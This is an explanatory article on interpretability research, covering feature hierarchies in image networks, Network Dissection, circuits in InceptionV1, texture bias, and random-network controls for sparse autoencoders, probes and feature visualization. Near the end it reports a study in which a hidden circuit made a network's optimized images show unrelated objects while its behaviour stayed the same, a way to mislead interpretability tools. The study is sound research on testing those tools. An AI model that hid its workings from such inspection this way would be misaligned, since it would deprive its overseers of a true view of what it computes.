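The randomization tests concern pictures that explain a single decision, but Zeiler and Fergus had used deconvnet to find out what each layer of a network learns to detect. They saw a hierarchy of features in their images, and reviews and a standard textbook repeated this interpretation. Images that barely depend on the chosen neuron can't support it alone, but other evidence, which does depend on the learned weights, supports a good part of it.

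### The claim and how it spread

The main figure in the 2013 paper shows the network one layer at a time, from lower to higher. Zeiler and Fergus described layer 2 as responding to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 captured textures, such as mesh patterns, and also printed text. Layer 4 was more specific to particular classes, with feature maps for dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 showed entire objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. They wrote that the projections "show the hierarchical nature of the features in the network".

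The idea of a hierarchy of features is older than the deconvnet images. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe a "standard model" from neuroscience in which neurons higher in the visual system respond to more complex features, and they say that the design of convolutional networks roughly follows that system. The deconvnet images therefore seemed to confirm what many researchers already expected.

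In 2015, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton gave the same account in their *Nature* review of deep learning. The first layer finds edges, the second finds arrangements of edges, the third assembles these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers "detect objects as combinations of these parts". A year later, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville used Zeiler and Fergus's images in an introductory figure of their textbook *Deep Learning*. The figure shows a progression from pixels to edges, to corners and contours, to object parts, and then to the object's name. A student could easily take the images for direct views of what the hidden layers contain.

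Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, call this account the "shape hypothesis". Their list of supporting findings begins with deconvnet images, although Mahendran and Vedaldi had shown two years earlier how little such images depend on the neuron. The list also includes experiments in which networks judged shapes much as people do, so the images were not the only evidence for the hypothesis.

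### Patches and drawings

Each block in the 2013 figure shows nine patches of photographs and nine deconvnet images made from them. Selecting the patches requires only the activations from the forward pass, so different weights would give different patches. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that the selected photograph already represents the neuron before deconvnet runs.

The nine patches for one layer-4 feature map are dog faces, and its drawings also show dog faces, with prominent eyes and noses. If the fixed-photograph test carries over to this layer, the drawings will still show dog faces when the backward pass starts from the feature map for birds' legs but uses the same nine photographs and pooling switches. The birds' legs in that map's own block are there because the search picked nine photographs of birds, whose switches then shaped the drawings. The two feature maps do respond to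 different things, but the evidence for this is in which photographs the search picked for each.

The test may not carry over exactly. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested no layer below the last pooling layer. They also could not obtain a copy of Zeiler and Fergus's network, and their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the published ones. The chosen neuron's influence seems to fade gradually with depth, so some of it may remain in layer 4.

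Zeiler and Fergus noticed that the nine patches in a block vary more than the nine drawings, and took this as a sign that the drawings isolate the structure that matters. But a procedure that drops colour and flat areas will make almost any set of dog photographs look more alike, because it removes differences such as coat colour.

The layer-5 feature map for grass is harder to dismiss, because its patches had little in common and only the drawings emphasized the grass. If the drawings just copied the patches, the foreground objects should have been as clear as the grass. Redrawing the same patches from another layer-5 neuron would show whether the emphasis on grass depended on which neuron was chosen. Covering the grass and measuring the feature map's activity would be a more direct check.

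The 2016 finding means that a drawing is not independent evidence of what a neuron detects, so dog-face patches and their matching dog-face drawings count as a single piece of evidence. Drawings are still somewhat useful in the lowest layers, where they depend more on the neuron and its filters. Zeiler and Fergus used them there to improve AlexNet. They saw aliasing, a false pattern that comes from sampling an image too coarsely, in the layer-2 drawings and traced it to first-layer filters that moved four pixels at a time. They reduced the step to two pixels and the filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7. The correct label was then missing from the network's five best guesses for 16.5% of validation photographs, down from 18.1%.

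### What depth alone contributes

The patches also grow with depth, and this growth has nothing to do with learning. A neuron's receptive field follows from the sizes and steps of the filters and pooling windows below it. For Zeiler and Fergus's network, which takes in images 224 pixels wide, the arithmetic gives:

| Layer | Width of the receptive field in pixels | Share of the image's width | Features reported in 2013 |
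|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 12% | Corners, edges with colours |
| 3 | 75 | 33% | Textures, text |
| 4 | 107 | 48% | Dog faces, birds' legs |
| 5 | 139 | 62% | Whole objects |

Each first-layer neuron receives input from a patch of the image only 7 pixels across. That is too small to show a dog, whereas a patch 139 pixels across often does if the photograph is of a dog. Part of the progression from edges to objects would therefore appear in such a figure even if the network had random weights.

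The size of the receptive field does not explain why nine patches out of 50,000 photographs all show dog faces. That agreement is the real evidence in the figure, although it covers only the neuron's very strongest responses. About 120 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so the validation set has around 6,000 photographs of dogs. The nine patches don't show how the neuron responds to the other dogs, or how many cats and teddy bears activate it almost as strongly.

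Zeiler and Fergus also tested the layers without visualizing their features, by training a simple classifier on the output of each layer in turn. They used Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 object categories. Accuracy rose from 44.8% with layer 1 to 72.3% with layer 3 and 86.2% with layer 5. The output of higher layers therefore makes objects easier to tell apart, though the features could be textures as well as parts.

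In another experiment, they covered the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in photographs of five dogs and recorded which layer-5 values went up or down. These changes were more consistent across the dogs than the changes from covering random areas. This suggests that the layer responds similarly to matching parts, but five photographs are a small sample.

### Measuring what units respond to

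Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's judgment of the patches with a measurement. They call a filter together with its feature map a unit, and compare each unit with photographs in which every pixel has labels for the concepts it belongs to, such as "dog", "leg", "striped" or "red". The procedure uses only forward passes, so the objection to deconvnet doesn't apply:

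1. Run all the photographs through the network and find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the unit's feature map to the size of the photograph and mark the area above that level.
3. Compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked area with the area of each concept, over the whole collection.
4. Give the unit the label of its best concept, and count it as a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

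They included an AlexNet with random weights in their comparison, but reported its result only as a bar in a chart and did not discuss it. They also tracked one AlexNet as it trained on photographs of scenes, which is a more informative control. The network started from random weights, and detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 photographs each, or roughly one pass through the collection. Its architecture stayed the same, so receptive field size can't explain the change.

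Two of the project's results pages show how the last convolutional layer developed during training. MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* describes the layer after about 12,000 steps, when ten units matched grass and at least nine matched sky. MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* describes it after 2.4 million steps. By then, only slightly more units matched a concept, but the number of concepts had doubled and included lamps, waterfalls and many textures. Some units had switched concepts, for instance from road to car.

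Bau and colleagues also checked whether their procedure would find concepts in any mixture of the units. They randomly rotated the layer's 256 outputs, which replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all of them and loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned individual units with concepts that people recognize, and the matches were not due to chance from having many concepts to choose from.

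An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), counts the kinds of units in each layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. It uses short descriptions that people had written after looking at each unit's top patches, and includes only those that other people accepted as valid.

| Units described as | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
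| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

The overall direction agrees with the 2013 account, with colours and textures at the bottom and mostly objects at the top, but the stages are less neat. Texture units are most common in layer 4, and objects far outnumber parts in every layer that has parts, so no layer of parts comes before the objects. The order is a little clearer in VGG-16. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found the most kinds of parts (25) two layers below the last convolutional layer and the most kinds of objects (51) in the last one, which still had 22 kinds of parts.

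Both networks had learned only from scene labels, such as "kitchen" or "ski resort". Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) had first reported, in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, that such networks develop units that detect objects, even without object labels.

### How good the detectors are

A threshold of 0.04 seems very low for a number that can reach 1. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that few units exceed even 0.04, that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, and that a match doesn't show what the network uses the unit for.

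The low values are partly a result of the method, because a unit marks only 0.5% of all positions. If a concept covers 5% of them, a unit that marks nothing else has an IoU of only 0.005/0.05, or 0.1. For the same concept, a unit that just reaches 0.04 has about 42% of its marked area on the concept, compared with 5% by chance. This is a strong preference, but more than half of the unit's strongest responses fall on something else.

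Gale and colleagues doubt that such units should be called "object detectors". They recorded how units in the upper layers of AlexNet responded to 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. Even the most selective units missed many photographs of their preferred class, responded to many of other classes, or both. A few units from VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors did no better. Gale and colleagues blame measures based only on a unit's strongest responses. Under one common measure, a unit counts as a detector if more than three quarters of the 60 photographs that activate it most strongly show the same object. Sixty is a small fraction of the roughly 720 photographs per class that AlexNet had classified correctly on average.

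An example from VGG-16 shows how both sides can be right. Bau and colleagues found a unit that responds to airplanes and tested it on ImageNet, which the network had not trained on. With a simple threshold, the unit separated the two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on airplanes and its accuracy on everything else. If both rates were 85.6%, then in a set with one photograph from each class, the unit would usually respond to both airplanes, but also to about 144 of the other photographs. The unit has clearly learned something about airplanes, but almost all the photographs it responded to in such a set would show something else.

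Gale and colleagues' test is also stricter than the claim about parts requires. A unit that detects wheels should respond to cars, bicycles and trucks, so it will fail as a detector for any one of those classes. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that layer 5 units detect whole objects than against the claim that units in the middle layers detect parts.

Bau and colleagues switched off some of the network's units to find out what it uses them for. The four units in the last convolutional layer that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, and without the 20 most important units it fell to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept only those 20 units and switched off the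 other 492, accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7%. The other classes gave similar results on average. The network therefore relies on these units, which answers part of the 2023 objection. But the experiment links units to scenes, and doesn't show that the network builds its object units out of part units.

### Images from noise and features traced through the weights

A hierarchy requires that units in one layer combine those below, and the weights between the layers can show this directly. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined such weights in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. They first had to label the neurons, which they did partly with activation maximization. Mahendran and Vedaldi's objection does not apply here, because activation maximization starts from noise instead of a photograph chosen for the neuron.

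Gale and colleagues note that changing pixels freely to excite a neuron often produces noise that nobody can interpret. Researchers therefore add constraints, and one method uses a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, to produce the image. For one AlexNet feature map the image resembles a lighthouse, and some of its realism surely comes from the generator. But every neuron gets the same generator, so systematic differences between neurons' images must come from their weights. With deconvnet, the photograph changes along with the neuron, so differences between images could also come from the photographs.

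Optimized images should also be compared with images from untrained networks. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) generated textures with a random VGG network, and argues that if an untrained network gives similar visualizations, the visualizations explain the architecture rather than the training. The textures were made by matching whole layers to an example picture, which is a different task from exciting one neuron, so the result doesn't undermine the labels in InceptionV1.

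The clearest case in *Zoom In* is a neuron that responds to cars. Its strongest inputs from the layer below come from neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excite the car neuron in the upper part of its region and inhibit it in the lower part, and wheels do the opposite. The weights therefore encode that a car's windows are above its wheels. In another case, separate neurons for dog heads facing left and right inhibit each other and later feed into neurons that respond to either direction.

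This is direct evidence for the step from parts to objects, and it would disappear if the weights were random. It still depends on the labels being correct, since the explanation would be wrong if a neuron only seemed to detect wheels. Olah and colleagues tested some labels more thoroughly. They showed artificial curves at many angles to neurons that respond to curves. They also built new curve detectors by setting the weights by hand, and these behaved much like the learned ones.

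Olah and colleagues chose these examples because they were understandable, and the examples cover only a small part of the network. The researchers also found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In the layer after the car neuron, InceptionV1 spreads information about cars over neurons that mainly detect dogs. A sequence of parts and objects therefore describes some paths through the network, but not all of them.

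### Shape or texture

A network can build up complex features without recognizing objects by their shape. To test whether networks rely on shape, Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images by transferring the texture of one picture to the shapes in another, such as an elephant's skin to a cat. People and four networks sorted the images into 16 categories. The table covers only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and gives the percentage that matched each.

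| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Other results suggest why networks prefer texture. A modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right ImageNet label among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version, so local detail is enough for much of the task. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer revealed the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape over texture in 81% of cases. Because the architecture was the same, the preference for texture comes largely from the training images.

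VGG-16 chose shape less often than any other network in the test, but the backward images give a different impression. Guided backpropagation shows a cat as a crisp outline with eyes and whiskers, and a viewer will naturally conclude that VGG-16 relies on the outline. When Geirhos and colleagues showed only the edges of an object, the networks also recognized far fewer objects than people did, though this may be partly because line drawings were unlike the networks' training images.

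The conflict disappears if the outlines come from image recovery. The backward pass redraws edges wherever the recorded forward information preserves them, whether the decision depended on the cat's contour or on its fur. On this account, guided backpropagation should produce similar images of the cat for the ordinary ResNet-50 and the one trained on repainted photographs, even though the two networks use different cues.

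The texture result is harder to reconcile with the car neuron, which responds to a spatial arrangement even though its network classified by texture in more than two thirds of cases. Both findings can be true, because a class score combines many neurons, and those that respond to texture may outweigh the others when the cues disagree. Windows above wheels is also a local arrangement, which a network can detect without using the whole outline. The same uncertainty affects Network Dissection, because IoU measures where a unit responds, and a unit that matches "dog" could be responding to fur.

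As of 2026, there is good evidence that trained networks progress from simple features to complex ones, with more mixing between layers than the 2013 list suggests. Researchers still dispute the role of shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticized the test with conflicting cues because it forces a choice between them. They instead suppressed shape, texture and colour separately, and concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Other work still builds on the 2018 result. For example, *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) tries to make networks rely more on shape by changing how they pool.

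## Comparison with random networks as a test of later interpretability tools

Researchers have tested saliency maps by running the same analysis on a trained network and a randomized one. They have since applied this control to other interpretability tools, mostly for language models. Random networks often score about as well as trained ones. In the best-studied case, though, the tool finds different things in the two networks, and the score doesn't reflect the difference. This problem is milder than the one with guided backpropagation.

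### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts with a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and the layers of a transformer update these lists using the surrounding text. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and a sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network trained to rebuild the activations $x$ of one layer as a sum

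$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where the $d_j$ are learned directions and only a few of the numbers $z_j$ are above zero for any one token. There are many more directions than neurons. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope that it represents a single concept.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many to check by hand, so researchers have a language model read passages where a feature was active and write a description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. The feature's auto-interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are.

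Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, ran an early control on a one-layer transformer with random weights. They found that many of the features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and that the others were hard to interpret. They concluded that training adds structure beyond the statistics of the text.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the comparison to Pythia language models of several sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate autoencoders on five versions of each model:

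| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomized except embeddings | Learned | Random |
| Fully randomized | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
| Control | New noise each time a token occurs | Learned |

In the two randomized versions, the new weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the trained and random versions scored about the same, while the control was near chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, which fits the earlier result for one layer.

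The control fails even though its layers are trained, because the same word gets a different embedding each time it appears. A good score therefore seems to depend more on consistent embeddings than on trained layers.

### What the score misses

One feature from the largest model at step 0 was active on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. A participant in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that features that respond to a word regardless of its meaning are the easiest to score well, because "active on this word" is an easy rule to apply.

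Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy. They took the passages in which a feature was most active and computed the share $p_t$ of its activity that fell on each token $t$. The entropy is

$$-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

which is 0 for a feature active on one token and 3 for a feature equally active on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose toward the later layers. In the random ones it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Only the trained model had a clear group of features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

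Heap and colleagues therefore blame the score and do not claim that autoencoders fail on trained models. The paper's earlier title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, had emphasized the tool. In the forum thread, one participant endorsed a similar view from Leo Gao, who blamed the evaluation methods and bet that features from random networks would be much worse. The entropy results support that bet. But another commenter raised the concern that autoencoders may learn features of the data instead of the model, and the entropy results don't settle this. Even in a trained network, a feature can reflect patterns in the text that the network passes along without using.

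### Structure inherited from the input

A short calculation shows how a random layer can pass such patterns along. Suppose that the embeddings are already sums of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix $W$ then gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ has not, so an autoencoder trained on the output can find the same sparse pattern. This calculation leaves out steps in real layers such as the ReLU, but in simulations by Heap and colleagues, the pattern seemed to persist through these steps. They also found that a random two-layer network turned pure noise into output that was easier to describe with few features. Random layers may preserve sparse structure, create it, or both, and the paper does not establish which effect matters more in transformers.

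Random layers keep information about the input, and both guided backpropagation and autoencoders display it. But guided backpropagation recovers an image only because the backward ReLU stops the filters' contributions from cancelling. An autoencoder has no backward ReLU and reads the activations directly, much like the linear decoders that Spiridonov and colleagues used to recover image patches from random layers.

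Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture after the network's later layers were randomized. Heap and colleagues instead compared average scores, which can match even when two sets of features have none in common. Their result shows that a plausible description is no evidence of learned content, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder's features are independent of the network's weights.

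Random networks also do worse on some kinds of data. Heap and colleagues cite 2024 work on chess by Karvonen and others, in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because a concept often coincides with a rare word. A chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, depends on the arrangement of several pieces and need not appear so sparsely in the input.

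### Testing against many random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making comparison with random networks a standard statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the large number of regions tested.

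The proposed test applies the same tool to the trained network and to $B$ randomized copies. If $T$ is the tool's score for the trained network and $T_b$ its score for copy $b$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 copies, of which three do at least as well as the trained network, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The paper tries this comparison on probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. Each comparison uses 100 random networks.

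| Property | Model | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer is distinguishable |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | Only the middle layers do better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160m | The final layers do better |

Every BERT layer had beaten random guessing on the film reviews by a wide margin, so guessing was a misleading baseline. The place-name task shows why, because its random networks kept the trained embeddings. A probe on those embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and a probe after all the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained layers improved on the random ones, but much of the geographic information the probe found was already in the embeddings.

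*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other BERT layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already in the embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers, so the test measures what the trained layers add. The film review result is also consistent with a smaller effect, since BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers.

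The paper's claim that no such artifacts can remain if the copies are fully random is too strong. At the usual threshold of 0.05, up to one random network in twenty still passes by chance. Testing twelve layers separately raises the chance that at least one passes. That chance would reach 46% if the layers were independent, though in practice they are not.

The test also depends on what one randomizes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists milder alternatives to replacing every weight, such as randomizing one block, using a partly trained network, or rotating the activations, as Bau and colleagues did for Network Dissection. One has to randomize the later layers alone to see that guided backpropagation's pictures don't depend on them, which is a good argument for the milder versions.

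### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes the numbers $z_j$, and a decoder, which holds the directions $d_j$. In two baselines, they gave one of these parts random weights and kept them fixed. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

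The table shows results for one kind of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other outputs about Paris, such as the language people speak there.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
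|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues go too far in saying that their baselines match trained autoencoders, though the differences are often small. They report baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, but these use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all three. Across all their comparisons, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 cases for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

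The soft-frozen directions are also less random than their name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to that point. Two unrelated directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in size, so the limit still allows substantial learning. This is only part of the explanation, because tightening the limit to 0.95 still gave 0.637 for probing and 0.681 for causal editing.

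This experiment tests something different from Heap and colleagues' experiment. The language model is trained, so its activations contain learned information whichever directions the autoencoder uses. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, with 73,728 directions to choose from, some will correlate with a given concept by chance. Good scores therefore don't prove that the autoencoder has found the directions the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the evaluations, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

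Some scores do separate trained autoencoders from untrained ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several scores on photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Its own scores, which are based on matching features to labelled concepts, dropped sharply for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations. Another measure, CKNNA, which checks whether the same items are neighbours in two representations, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones, so choosing an autoencoder by CKNNA would have favoured the untrained one.

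### When the tool is too flexible or the test too easy

A tool can also supply structure that a random network lacks. Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers choose activations thought to hold one of the algorithm's variables, swap them between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. To find the variable, they fit a map from the activations to the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) allowed this map to be non-linear and reached over 80% accuracy on randomly initialized models. It concludes that the method is vacuous without limits on the map.

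This is a more serious problem for the tool than a matching auto-interpretability score. The swaps do produce the predicted outputs in a random model, so a more careful score wouldn't help. The map has to be restricted, and the conclusion then depends on whether the restriction is right.

With other tools, the random control works as intended. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the raw dimensions of language models, without an autoencoder. Its detection score, for which 0.5 is chance, was clearly higher in trained models:

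| Model | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 |

The random models still scored above chance, which the paper attributes to similarities between embeddings that pass through random layers. A search without labels found only one feature across the three random models. It was active on words with no obvious shared meaning, including "widely", "itched" and "installed". The control used one set of random weights per model, so it doesn't show how much the random scores vary.

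Passing such a control isn't enough either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) compared autoencoder features from two Pythia models with four kinds of null result, then took 600 features that had passed and tested them further on separate text. Only 46% of them passed, though that was far above the 7% pass rate for control features that were active equally often.

### Optimized images

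Activation maximization doesn't use the recorded masks and switches that undermine deconvnet. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether its images are reliable by comparing them with ordinary photographs instead of using a random network. If an optimized image for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do.

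Geirhos and colleagues compared how InceptionV1 processes photographs with how it processes images optimized for its class scores. Through the first two thirds of the network, an optimized image was about as similar to photographs of its own class as photographs of unrelated classes are to each other. The similarity rose only in the last third. They conclude that the optimized images don't explain how the network processes photographs.

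They also reversed the randomization test, keeping the network's behaviour almost the same while changing the picture. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image being optimized and routes the two differently. A unit for feathers could then respond normally to photographs while its optimized image showed a doughnut. Doing this for the whole output layer lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

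Ordinary networks contain no such circuit, so this result shows only what is possible. The comparison with photographs is better evidence about ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues recommend forming hypotheses from optimized images and confirming them with other methods, as Olah and colleagues did for their curve detectors.
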